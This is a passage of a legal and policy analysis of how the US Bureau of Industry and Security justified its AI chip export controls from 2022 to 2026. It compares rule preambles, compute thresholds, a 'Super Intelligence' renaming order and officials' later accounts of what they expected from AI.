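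Legion also argued that the models were "informational materials". Congress has barred the President from using the emergency-powers statute to restrict such materials, to protect the free exchange of ideas. As the Harvard Law Review essay on the letter points out, the EAR have no such limit, and Lutnick had cited ECRA as his authority. The essay suggests that the EAR's exception for published software is a closer equivalent and might have exempted Anthropic. That is also doubtful, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 but not copy it.

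No court seems to have ruled on any of this. Commerce withdrew its order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a July notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Under current law, ECRA may well allow this as long as the agency breaks no specific prohibition and respects the Constitution.

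The case also shows that few parties are in a good position to sue. Anthropic, which received the order, stayed out of the lawsuit and told reporters it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. Companies such as Nvidia depend on BIS for licenses, so they also have reason to avoid a public fight. A customer like Legion depends less on the agency's goodwill, but the government can end the customer's case by lifting the restriction.

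### Would a forecast hurt the government in court?

Even when a court examines the government's security reasons, it tends to defer to the government's predictions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American groups wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, which the government had designated as terrorist organizations. Congress had made it a crime to give such organizations training or expert advice. The government argued that even peaceful training could free up resources for violence and make the organizations look legitimate. It had no proof that these lessons would lead to an attack, and the Supreme Court didn't require any. The Court accepted that officials trying to prevent future harm often have to act on informed judgment.

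The Court took the same approach in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the American market, partly because the Chinese government might use it to collect data on Americans. TikTok called this speculation. The Court upheld the law unanimously, even though the government hadn't shown that China had ever obtained the data through TikTok. The Court accepted the prediction because it was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, such as China's laws on cooperation with its intelligence services and its record of collecting data on Americans.

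Both cases involved restrictions on speech, which courts usually review most strictly. If a prediction can justify restricting speech, it should be easier to defend one that supports a license requirement for hardware, which a court would barely review. BIS could say openly, with very little legal risk, that it expects AI to surpass human researchers within a few years.

This comparison is limited because the Court was reviewing a law passed by Congress in both cases, and judges defer more to Congress than to an agency. The predictions were also about how people would behave, which intelligence officials have long experience judging. Nobody has comparable experience with AI that can do its own research, so a judge might hesitate to treat an official's view of it as expert judgment.

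*TikTok* also offers some support for careful wording. The government had given a second reason for the law, that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw on the app. This reason was legally riskier because it concerned the content of speech. The Court relied on data collection alone and found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason by itself. A government lawyer could conclude that it helps to have a safe reason available. But the Court upheld the law despite the riskier reason, so the lesson is to include a safe reason as well. BIS could do that by publishing a forecast alongside its military evidence.

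### Actual and perceived risk

When BIS released the first chip rule on October 7, 2022, its lawyers had just won two rulings that made a successful lawsuit over the rule's reasoning very unlikely. On July 8, the D.C. Circuit rejected FedEx's challenge to the way BIS holds shipping companies responsible for illegal exports, and on July 19 it rejected a similar challenge by Changji.

Agency lawyers may still worry about lawsuits despite ECRA's exemption. They learn to draft under the general law, and many of them move between agencies. The Commerce Department had lost the census case in 2019, and the Pentagon had lost to Xiaomi the year before the chip rule. BIS also issues some rules under emergency powers, which ECRA's exemption doesn't cover. Someone who works on both kinds of rule might find it simplest to write every preamble as if a judge would check each sentence. Lawyers also have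 little reason to keep a risky claim, because supervisors rarely criticize them for deleting one and keeping it is very unlikely to help in court.

BIS claimed the foreign affairs exception in 2022 when it didn't need to, which offers some support for this, since its lawyers were evidently willing to protect the rule against a risk that was already remote. But that protection concerned procedure and took a sentence or two to add. It doesn't show that anyone removed a forecast about AI for the same reason.

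A lawyer with this habit also wouldn't object to every forecast. A cautious reviewer would naturally ask what BIS could cite, and BIS had a source for the forecast about China's nuclear warheads. In 2022, an official who expected AI to overtake human researchers might have had only a few researchers' papers and a private conviction to support that forecast. Habitual caution would then have kept it out, even though no court was likely to examine it. Once BIS could cite government assessments of advanced AI, the same habit would give it less reason for silence.

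## What do the chip rules say about the future of AI?

By January 2025, BIS could cite government assessments of advanced AI, and it cited two in the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule. It looked further ahead there than in its other main chip restrictions, but still gave no date for anything it expected AI to do. In October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and November 2026, it based its case mainly on weapons, armies, spying and surveillance. When it discussed what AI might do, it usually used the words "can" or "could".

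### Five preambles, one checklist

The table below compares the opening arguments of five preambles, where BIS explains the danger. For each, it lists the military or weapons dangers BIS named, what BIS expected of AI, any date or probability, any claim about technological leadership, and the part of ECRA that BIS cited. All five rules added restrictions, whereas the January 2026 rule on H200 chips relaxed one, so BIS had to argue for loosening controls.

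| Rule | Military or weapons danger | What BIS expected of AI | Date or probability | Technological leadership | Part of ECRA cited | Quotation and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Military uses already under way in China, weapons design | AI applications could improve data processing and analysis | Within a decade, for China's nuclear warheads | BIS said in 2023 that it had tried not to undercut the US lead | 4811(2): military programs, weapons proliferation, human rights | "decision making, planning, and logistics" (Background) |
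| October 2023 | Weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems | Advanced models can improve the design and use of weapons | None | A reason to keep the controls narrow | 4811(3): leadership | "its goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States" (Background, part A, p. 73458) |
| December 2024 | China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction, hacking | Advanced models can help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction | 2049, for a "world class" Chinese military | China's self-sufficiency in chips harms the US lead | 4811(1), (2)(A)(iv) and (2)(D) | "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop WMD" (Background, part B, p. 96792) |
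| January 2025 | Military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction, hacking | Improvement may continue, and better models will help malicious actors | None | A reason to delay compliance | 4811(3): leadership | "Performance improvements may continue" (Background, part a) |
| November 2026 | More effective weapons, hacking, disinformation | Advanced models can support military and intelligence work | None | Claimed in the press release, not in the argument | No particular clause | "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities" (Background, after the list of changes) |

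The checklist also included any mention of AI that matches or surpasses people in general ability. BIS does not mention artificial general intelligence in any of these arguments. The November 2026 rule uses the words "Super Intelligence" throughout, but only as the official name for AI.

Five rules are a small sample, and the Biden administration issued four of them. The November 2026 rule came from a different administration, had different credited drafters and dealt with a different problem, and any of these differences could explain a change in its wording. Two of the rows also rest partly on the same assessment, published in February 2024 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. In December 2024 BIS listed four things that advanced AI could do: enable military and intelligence applications, help non-experts build weapons of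 mass destruction, support hacking, and assist mass surveillance. Six weeks later it gave the same four in the same order and credited them to that office.

None of the five arguments contains a forecast about AI if a forecast needs a date or a probability. A looser definition would include the January 2025 statement that better models "will" help malicious actors, and might also include some of the sentences with "can". A 41-page rule could also contain a prediction outside these arguments, for example beside a technical threshold.

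The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't put everything it tells industry into the preambles of its rules. In 2023, a commenter asked it to publish the policy justifications for its existing controls on electronics and computers, or at least show them to its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. BIS replied that it tries to share this background with the committees, particularly in closed sessions. It added that it had made every effort to share open-source information about its policy objectives, so it is unclear how much of its case depended on other material.

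### From radar to AI models

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its chip controls mainly by pointing to what it said China was already doing, such as using advanced systems for radar and jamming. AI was a fairly small part of the argument. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) later described the concern that advanced chips could give China "enhanced data processing and analysis capabilities, including through AI applications".

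That description could have been written by an official who thought of AI as very good software for sorting radar signals, or by one who expected far more and chose not to mention it. BIS released the rule eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people in government would have needed a particular reason to describe AI in such limited terms.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave AI models a bigger role in its reasons for the controls. It wrote that China wanted advanced chips to develop and deploy these models, which could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance tools. It also wrote that China's goal was to surpass the United States and its allies militarily. BIS stated that goal as a fact and the usefulness of the models as a possibility, and it did not say how much the models might improve a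 weapon.

By 2023 BIS's argument was still military but much more general. A control justified by radar and jamming depends on how AI helps with those two tasks, but BIS was now treating AI as something that could improve almost any weapon. Even an official who expected AI to transform warfare within a few years could have accepted that description as accurate.

The December 2024 rule was mostly about chipmaking equipment. BIS argued that China wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry, and that this industry was a critical factor in the Communist Party's plan for a world-class military by 2049. It noted that Chinese state media had called chips the "main battlefield" of military-civil fusion, the policy of making civilian research serve the armed forces. The 2049 date, 25 years away, was China's own target for its military, and the ten-year prediction about warheads in 2022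 came from an intelligence assessment, so BIS did not have to work out either one itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security raised AI when it introduced a new control on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside a processor and feeds it data. It explained that advanced AI models need this memory, then listed four dangers. One was that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. That danger is an odd fit for an argument about the Chinese military, which already has experts, because it concerns what AI could do for almost anybody.

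BIS worried that a chatbot could help an amateur make a nerve agent, but it did not match that worry to the statute very carefully. It justified the memory control under two clauses of ECRA, one on contributions to another country's "military potential" and one on foreign policy, including human rights. An amateur making a nerve agent would not add to any country's military potential. The clause on proliferation of weapons of mass destruction would have fit better, and BIS had quoted it a page earlier when restating the reasons for the 2022 rule.

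In this passage, BIS gave a reason broader than the clauses it cited, and the mismatch seems not to have troubled it. If BIS had been under legal pressure to give only reasons the statute covered, we would expect a narrower one here.

### The January 2025 preamble

In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security began its discussion of danger with the technology itself, then turned to military uses. It wrote that AI models had improved strikingly over ten years in reasoning, coding, and recognizing and creating images and voices. It said they could increasingly support "AI agents", programs that act on digital and physical systems as well as answer questions. This let laypeople write code or use scientific tools that had once required specialized skills.

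BIS then wrote that performance improvements "may continue" as developers make their models larger and more efficient. In the next sentence, it reported a conclusion reached by experts across the government: as models "continue to improve, they will enable malicious actors" to do things that pose profound risks. BIS thus took for granted the improvement it had described as only possible one sentence earlier.

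The second sentence is the closest any of the five arguments comes to a forecast about AI. It is a firm prediction about models that did not exist yet, and BIS attributed it to experts. But it would be very hard to prove wrong, because it includes no date or estimate of the risk that a skeptic could dispute. It also leaves open how much models will improve, so it would be true whether they became slightly better at explaining chemistry or surpassed every human scientist.

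BIS supported the prediction with two government reports from 2024. One was the intelligence assessment behind the list of four dangers. In the other, the Department of Homeland Security found that advances in AI may make it easier for governments and private groups to develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For example, BIS said that a model trained on the workings of chemical compounds or biological sequences could provide protocols and help with troubleshooting, so that people without training could design and produce a weapon cheaply.

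In BIS's account, the danger comes from anyone who obtains a sufficiently capable model, as well as from foreign armies. A worldwide license requirement fits that concern much better than it fits a worry about the Chinese military. Terrorism and weapons proliferation are familiar subjects in export control, and ECRA names both. BIS added that AI would lead to more of both by supplying skills that used to take people years to acquire.

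The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also described AI's future benefits, which no military argument required. It wrote that advanced models in trustworthy hands could bring significant economic and social gains, and repeated a claim from an earlier rule that AI might improve access to healthcare, education and food and help with problems such as climate change. These statements are as broad and uncertain as anything BIS wrote about danger, but they helped it explain why many countries should still get chips under certain conditions. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a note to clients, described the rule as a framework for managing "the spread of AI", and BIS could hardly justify allowing that spread without describing AI's benefits.

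BIS had written the narrower rule on memory chips six weeks before the worldwide control, under the same statute and the same exemption from court review. So the law did not stop BIS from discussing AI's future when it was relevant to a rule. Because the worldwide control reached dozens of friendly countries, BIS needed a reason other than China's army, and it cited the growing abilities of AI models.

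### What the compute thresholds imply

A numerical threshold in a rule can imply an expectation about AI that isn't stated in the preamble. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) if training it had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training computation is a rough proxy for a model's ability, because developers had generally got better models by training larger ones on more data.

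Few if any models on the market had reached that level in January 2025. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold. BIS was therefore writing a control mainly for future models. Officials probably expected larger models soon and thought that these would be more dangerous than GPT-4.

However, President Biden had already used the same threshold in an October 2023 executive order to decide which developers had to report to the government on their models. BIS may have adopted it without estimating for itself what a model of that size could do. At most, the threshold marks where officials thought serious risk might begin. We can't infer from it whether they expected AI to stop advancing a little above that point or go far beyond it.

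BIS could set its main chip threshold without a theory about future AI, because it could set it just below the performance of a chip already on sale. In October 2023, it put the threshold at a total processing performance of 4,800, slightly below the 4,992 of Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020.

The AI Diffusion Rule's limits on countries reveal more about how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected AI to change. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a BIS page of guidance for exporters, describes a three-year plan to reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models" and the largest clusters of chips "at any given time". That last phrase implies that BIS expected the most advanced model of 2027 to be different from that of 2025, and wanted the control to cover whichever model was most advanced at the time.

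For most countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo, the rule allowed a total of 790 million units of processing performance per country from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In ordinary training with 16-bit numbers, that allocation provides about 4.9 × 10^19 operations per second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, but if they did useful work 40 percent of the time, a country that put its entire allocation into one data center could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months.

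The allocation would therefore not have stopped a country from training a model at the frontier of January 2025, but it would have started to matter as frontier models required more computation. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, close to the pace outside researchers had measured, a leading run at the end of 2027 would need 64 times as much computation as one at the start of 2025. The same 50,000 chips would take about ten years to complete it. A limit at this level makes much more sense if officials expected rapid growth to continue than if they expected it to stall.

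Officials could have wanted such a limit simply because chips are easier to smuggle out of a country that has a great many of them. The cap also had a large exception. According to the guidance, chips going to companies with a special authorization did not count against the country's total, so BIS was partly steering the biggest clusters toward operators it had vetted. BIS also declined to set allocations beyond 2027 because security needs, world politics and the AI industry were all changing.

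The November 2026 rule's threshold for rented computing power is far lower, at 12 million units, or about 760 H100s. On the same assumptions, a customer at that threshold would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations. Using 8-bit numbers would cut the time to about five years, which is still longer than anyone spends training a leading model.

The low threshold suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to catch more than the training of frontier models. BIS wrote that the rule covers computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it. A low threshold also makes it harder for a customer to collect a lot of computing power in small pieces from unconnected data centers. Neither purpose depends on a belief about how capable the next generation of AI will be. Morrison Foerster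 reports that in the same rule, BIS deleted the classification for model weights, and with it the threshold of 10^26.

### Leadership as a reason for restraint

BIS cited ECRA's paragraph on technological leadership in two of the five arguments, but both times to explain why it was being lenient with exporters.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had taken a "calibrated approach" to the October 2022 controls to avoid undercutting US technology leadership or interfering unduly with trade. In the next sentence, it cited the paragraph on leadership in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). In January 2025 it quoted that paragraph, along with ECRA's call for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", and concluded that it could best serve American leadership by giving exporters until May to comply. BIS didn't argue either time that the United States had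 to stay ahead because of what AI would become.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closer to describing a race in AI when it wrote that Beijing was shaping its chip industry in ways that helped China and hurt the American and allied lead in technology. That treats a rival's progress as a harm to the United States, as an official worried about such a race might. But BIS was writing about chips, and it justified the restrictions under ECRA by citing foreign policy and China's military potential. It did not cite the leadership paragraph or the clause on US military superiority to support them.

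BIS may have avoided the leadership argument because critics could have quoted the statute's warnings about American competitiveness in response. If so, the statute influenced the wording, but much less than if it had forced BIS to give military reasons. A simpler possibility is that BIS thought the military grounds were enough.

### "Super Intelligence" in November 2026

The November 2026 rule repeatedly refers to "Super Intelligence", in terms such as "advanced SI semiconductors" and "advanced SI models". Superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

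BIS had to use the term because of an executive order. President Trump signed the order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order followed a White House summit with technology executives and made "Super Intelligence" and "SI" the preferred terms for official documents. Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) adds that the order covers agencies' communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged. BIS cites the order, number 14434, in the first footnote to its rule.

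Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" before the government had settled on what the term meant. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). BIS published its rule nine days before that period ended on November 28, so BIS is very unlikely to have used the term to predict superhuman machines.

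The change was also incomplete. BIS still wrote "AI Diffusion Rule" when it rescinded the Biden administration's rule, and it referred technical questions to the head of its "AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division". Giella found in early December that some federal agencies were still using "AI", although Trump had called anyone who didn't use the new term "the enemy". Trump also said that "super intelligence" was a much more accurate term. His remark may be evidence of what he thinks of the technology, but BIS's use of the term shows only that it followed an instruction.

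The argument is much the same as it was under Biden. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that large amounts of computing power can train and run advanced AI models that support military and intelligence work ("AI" is restored here where the text has "SI"). Its examples were more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption", theft of algorithms, and "weaponized disinformation". The main change from the Biden rules is that BIS no longer mentioned non-experts or human rights, and added stolen algorithms and disinformation.

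By then, BIS no longer had to predict some of these dangers. Five months earlier, Commerce had cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in a dispute about what they could already help hackers do. A sentence about AI and cyber-espionage that would have been a guess in 2022 could describe existing capabilities in 2026. As models improve, BIS can keep using nearly the same words while they become more literally true, which makes it harder to tell from a preamble how far ahead the agency was looking.

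Other parts of the list look ahead a little. BIS wrote of "more effective" weapons of mass destruction, which suggests that AI might contribute something new to weapons design. But BIS didn't say how soon, or whether a model would assist weapons scientists or replace them. The rule's description of what AI can do is quite restrained for a rule written in the name of Super Intelligence.

The order has also made real forecasts harder to express. An official who wanted to warn in a preamble that AI might surpass the best human researchers in every field would normally call such a system "superintelligence", but in federal documents that word now also covers spam filters. The official would have to describe the idea at length instead. From September 2026 onward, anyone who searches government documents for mentions of superhuman AI will also find many rules that have nothing to do with it.

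### The exemption for recommender systems

The November 2026 drafters decided to allow recommender systems, which predict what a person will want to watch or buy next. That decision may be the clearest sign of what the drafters feared. Online shops and social media companies run these systems on advanced chips, sometimes in very large numbers.

BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems from the new control on data centers. A Chinese video company could therefore rent thousands of restricted chips in Malaysia to choose the next clip for its viewers, and the data center wouldn't need a license under this control. If the company used the same chips to train a large language model, the data center would need one.

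Officials who mainly wanted to weaken Chinese technology companies, or to limit the total computing power available to China, would have had little reason to exempt recommenders. Recommenders help these companies sell goods and advertising, and the companies can spend the profits on AI research. The exemption fits better with a fear of specific things advanced models can do, such as helping to design weapons or break into computers.

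The exemption for recommenders does not show whether the fear behind the rules was about the present or the future. An official who expected AI to automate scientific research within five years could also have exempted them, since a system that ranks videos is unlikely to lead to an automated scientist. But that official might have worried more about enforcement, because a data center can switch chips from ranking videos to training a language model without moving anything. Someone who believed that a few months' lead could be decisive would probably hesitate to leave thousands of chips within a rival's reach.

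The exemption is a little awkward because BIS listed disinformation among the dangers of advanced models, yet a social media company's recommender determines which posts millions of people see. The government had made this point against TikTok, arguing that China might secretly manipulate what Americans watched. In the November rule, BIS seems to have been thinking of models that produce false stories or fake videos rather than the systems that distribute them. It may also have relied on the word "commercial" to keep recommenders that a government used for propaganda out of the exemption.

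Officials may have had less principled reasons for wanting an exemption for shopping and video. American firms sell chips to data centers in Southeast Asia, which earn money from Chinese internet companies. The exemption would protect part of that business and reduce complaints from Beijing and the host countries. Officials could then have looked for a way to justify it on security grounds. BIS's statement that recommenders "do not pose the same national security threat" would suit that purpose, because it compares them with other uses but doesn't specify how dangerous either is.

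## Why might a rule leave out a forecast that officials held?

BIS never included a dated forecast about advanced AI in its arguments for the chip restrictions. That is an omission only if the officials behind the rules had such forecasts, and some of them did, at least loosely. But nearly all the evidence comes from interviews they gave years later, and it concerns a small group at the White House. The same people also say that the military justification for the rules was true and didn't depend on what they expected of AI.

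### What officials said in 2022

The clearest statement from the time is a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, dropped the "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, including advanced chips for computing and memory.

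Sullivan gave broad reasons. He said better computing was producing discoveries in almost every scientific field, creating economic growth and "driving advanced military modernization efforts". He also described the recent controls on Russia as proof that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces in battle. Two weeks later Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, presented the same strategy in a discussion published by Brookings (2022).

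In the October preamble, BIS wrote about missiles, radar and jamming but left out Sullivan's principle. A reader would not have learned from it that the White House now wanted the largest possible lead for its own sake. But the principle was a policy aim rather than a forecast. Sullivan did not predict that AI would match human ability at any task, and he gave no date.

ECRA doesn't apply to speeches, so if the statute had been the only thing keeping a bold forecast out of the rule, Sullivan could have made that forecast in a speech. He didn't, so either he didn't hold such a forecast or he had some other reason not to share it.

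The White House may at least have considered the possibility. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* includes an extract from a news article about a planning exercise that Sullivan assembled in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might go. The scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive work. This is weak evidence of a forecast, because governments rehearse many things they don't expect.

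### What they said later

Chris McGuire, who spent almost three years on the National Security Council staff under Biden, has given the fullest account of what the group expected. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire said the group had a "theory" in 2021 and 2022 that the scaling laws would hold. Scaling laws are measured patterns in how AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power. If the laws held, AI would improve exponentially, and the country that controlled the chips would have a great advantage.

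McGuire described AI that could think as well as people, make logistical decisions in a war and make better battlefield decisions than human commanders. Whoever had the better AI would also have an advantage in hacking. Some colleagues were completely convinced this would happen, while McGuire thought it "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee". That view just about counts as a forecast, because it gives a rough probability for a future ability.

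In the October 2022 preamble, BIS mentioned military decisions, planning and logistics, which are much the same functions that McGuire expected AI to take over. But BIS did not say how far AI might go. Someone who read the preamble would picture commanders using better software, whereas McGuire was picturing AI that could outperform them.

Ben Buchanan, who became the White House's special adviser on AI, has spoken about both what officials expected and the reasons they published. *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025) is an interview with him from March 2025, about seven weeks after BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. New York Times Opinion, which published the interview, described AGI as a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task, and listed former White House officials among the people saying that AGI was only a couple of years away. Buchanan said in the interview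 that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming", and that this would not arrive before the administration left office.

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS wrote that performance improvements "may continue". This is probably the best example of an official expecting more than BIS wrote in a rule. But BIS discussed the growing abilities of AI models at length in the rule's preamble, so the gap between what officials expected and what BIS wrote was smaller than in 2022.

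In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that when officials justified the 2022 controls, they talked about nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other uses of the chips "before even considering really powerful AI systems". He called everything in that justification "completely true" and said the policy made sense without any assumption about AGI.

### How much weight these accounts can bear

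McGuire and Buchanan both spoke after ChatGPT had made their view of computing power look very good, and people who turn out to be right tend to remember having been surer than they were. Buchanan admits that in 2021 these were hypotheses that "I believed were sound but couldn't prove to anyone". But he had already argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. That article supports the claim about chips but is little evidence about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, which followed the first rule.

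Some of them now have a financial interest too. Buchanan disclosed in late 2025 that he advises Anthropic and other AI companies. Chhabra has joined Anthropic, and explained in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the company emphasizes export controls because it regards hardware as America's advantage for the next several years. Such a company benefits if people remember the controls as farsighted. But self-interest doesn't explain why Buchanan insisted that the policy worked just as well without AGI. An official who mainly wanted credit for foresight would not say that, though one worried about being accused of pretext might.

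The group was also small. Buchanan names four colleagues who arrived with convictions about computing power: Chhabra, McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. Others were less impressed, and Buchanan remembers one saying in a meeting that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory, but that they were dealing with practice. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay in the Cairo Review, traces the idea of restricting computing hardware partly to researchers who worried about AI's dangers, before it became part of policy on China. Even if that history is right about where a few advisers got the idea, it doesn't show what everyone who approved the rule believed.

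A more modest belief was probably common among officials. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that Biden's staff thought America's lead in AI was at stake and critical for national security. An official could believe this without expecting machines to become smarter than people.

### What each explanation predicts

Several things could have kept the stronger expectations out of the rules. Officials wrote rules, letters, speeches and press releases for different audiences, so what we would expect to find in each depends on the explanation.

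| Explanation | Rules | Letters to companies | Speeches and press releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials wanted to fit the statute | Military where the power requires it, freer elsewhere | Military, in the EAR's own words | Franker than the rules |
| They thought military use was reason enough | Military | Military | Military, and unchanged years later |
| They wanted allies to join | Military, especially when BIS needs matching controls | Little effect, as allies don't normally see them | As guarded as the rules |
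| They feared a world trade case | Close to the treaty's military exception | Little effect | As guarded as the rules, since China can quote both |
| They were protecting secrets | General claims with few details | The same | The same |
| They didn't want to admit slowing China's AI | Narrow, listed dangers | Little effect | Denials of any wider aim |
| Departments disagreed | Broad wording that all could accept | More specific, if fewer people cleared them | Officials contradict one another |

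The is-informed letters support the first explanation more than the diplomatic explanations. Commerce cited a military end use in its August 2022 letter to Nvidia because the section it relied on required one. The letter was private, so it wasn't written for the Dutch government or a trade panel. Sullivan spoke more frankly in a speech a few weeks later, which also fits the first explanation.

ECRA explains the wording of press releases less well than the wording of rules. In December 2024 Matthew Axelrod, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, described the new chip controls as part of an effort to impede China's "military modernization, WMD programs, and ability to repress human rights". A press statement doesn't have to match any clause of ECRA, so Axelrod could have talked about an AI race, as Sullivan had come close to doing. The law might still have influenced the wording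 indirectly, since press officers often work from the rule.

### Wagner's "science charade"

The best-known argument that law can push agencies to give misleading reasons comes from environmental regulation. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, Wagner (1995) argued that agencies exaggerate science's role in setting limits on toxic chemicals to avoid answering for their policy choices. Even Conrad (2003), a lawyer for the chemical industry's trade association, called Wagner's article one of the previous decade's most significant law review articles on environmental regulation in *The Reverse Science Charade*.

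Formaldehyde is one of Wagner's examples. Scientists can count how many nasal tumors a high dose causes in laboratory mice, but they can't determine by experiment exactly what a low dose does to people. A regulator has to choose a method for estimating the human risk from the mouse results, and the choice depends partly on how cautious the regulator wants to be. Wagner uses the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-science" for such questions, which can be stated in scientific terms but which scientists can't answer.

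An agency that admitted to making a judgment call could lose in court, but it would probably win if it presented the same judgment as a calculation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had said that it couldn't quantify the cancer risk from benzene with any precision, and in 1980 the Supreme Court rejected its benzene standard. The agency then began producing precise estimates, although it knew that the available models could differ by a factor of a million. Meanwhile, judges tended to defer when an agency called a question scientific.

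Similarly, nobody in 2022 could establish whether or when AI would automate scientific research. Officials also had to decide how many lost sales a longer lead over China was worth, a judgment that neither scientific research nor intelligence could settle. Citing Chinese missiles might help Commerce avoid argument, as citing a tumor count helps an environmental agency, because most people assume that specialists know about such things.

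But the main mechanism in Wagner's argument is missing at BIS. That argument concerns agencies that expected a court to examine their evidence and that Congress had told to base their standards on science. Congress exempted BIS from ordinary judicial review and required no technical finding before it controls a chip. The agencies Wagner studied also buried their choices under pages of technical explanation, whereas BIS often explains too little for anyone to find the choice. If anything, Wagner's argument would lead one to expect thin preambles from an agency exempt from ordinary review.

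Wagner thought that agencies also had political and bureaucratic reasons to hide their policy choices, and those reasons carry over to export controls because they don't depend on lawsuits. A commerce secretary facing angry chip companies would find it easier to say that China's army uses the product than to say that some White House staff think a trend in AI research will continue. Wagner also allowed that a charade could be unintentional, with officials not noticing how much policy is mixed in with their facts. That may describe an agency with decades of practice in writing about weapons better than deliberate concealment does.

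### If military use was reason enough

Officials may have given military reasons simply because they believed them. Later statements by McGuire and Buchanan, made when neither had a rule to defend in government, support this. McGuire's account of powerful AI consists largely of military uses, and Buchanan stood by the published reasons three years later.

McGuire adds that the group didn't need to agree about the scaling laws, because the officials thought "the return on investment from this policy is very positive, no matter what." Keeping chips from China would matter enormously if AI kept improving, and the control would still be worth having if it didn't, because the same chips would be useful for weapons research. A drafter who accepts that reasoning doesn't need to include the uncertain forecast about AI progress in the preamble.

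A reason can justify having a control without justifying how strict it is. American scientists designed the warheads now in the US arsenal on computers far weaker than a single A100, and a weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than China's technology industry buys. Keeping a whole country from buying the best chips costs American companies a lot of money. Somebody who expected AI to outperform human commanders would accept that cost much more readily than somebody worried only about simulations of nuclear explosions. Expectations about AI probably influenced Buchanan, who described wanting the most aggressive version of the controls.

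In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, a ChinaTalk interview from October 2022, Wolf, a former senior BIS official, said that nothing in the rule indicated a purely economic motive. The stated argument was that a country needs advanced computing to modernize its military. Wolf noted that traditional controls had rested on a closer link between a particular item and a particular weapon.

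Officials' sincere belief in the military reasons is a better explanation for why the rule includes them than for why it leaves out the forecast. An official can believe a published reason and still rely on an unpublished one to decide how far the controls should go.

### Bringing allies along

The United States couldn't control chipmaking alone. McGuire says five companies produce the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The White House could have tried to use the American content in the foreign companies' machines to stop their sales, but it chose to negotiate. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan says the need to "bring allies along" was one of the limits on the policy.

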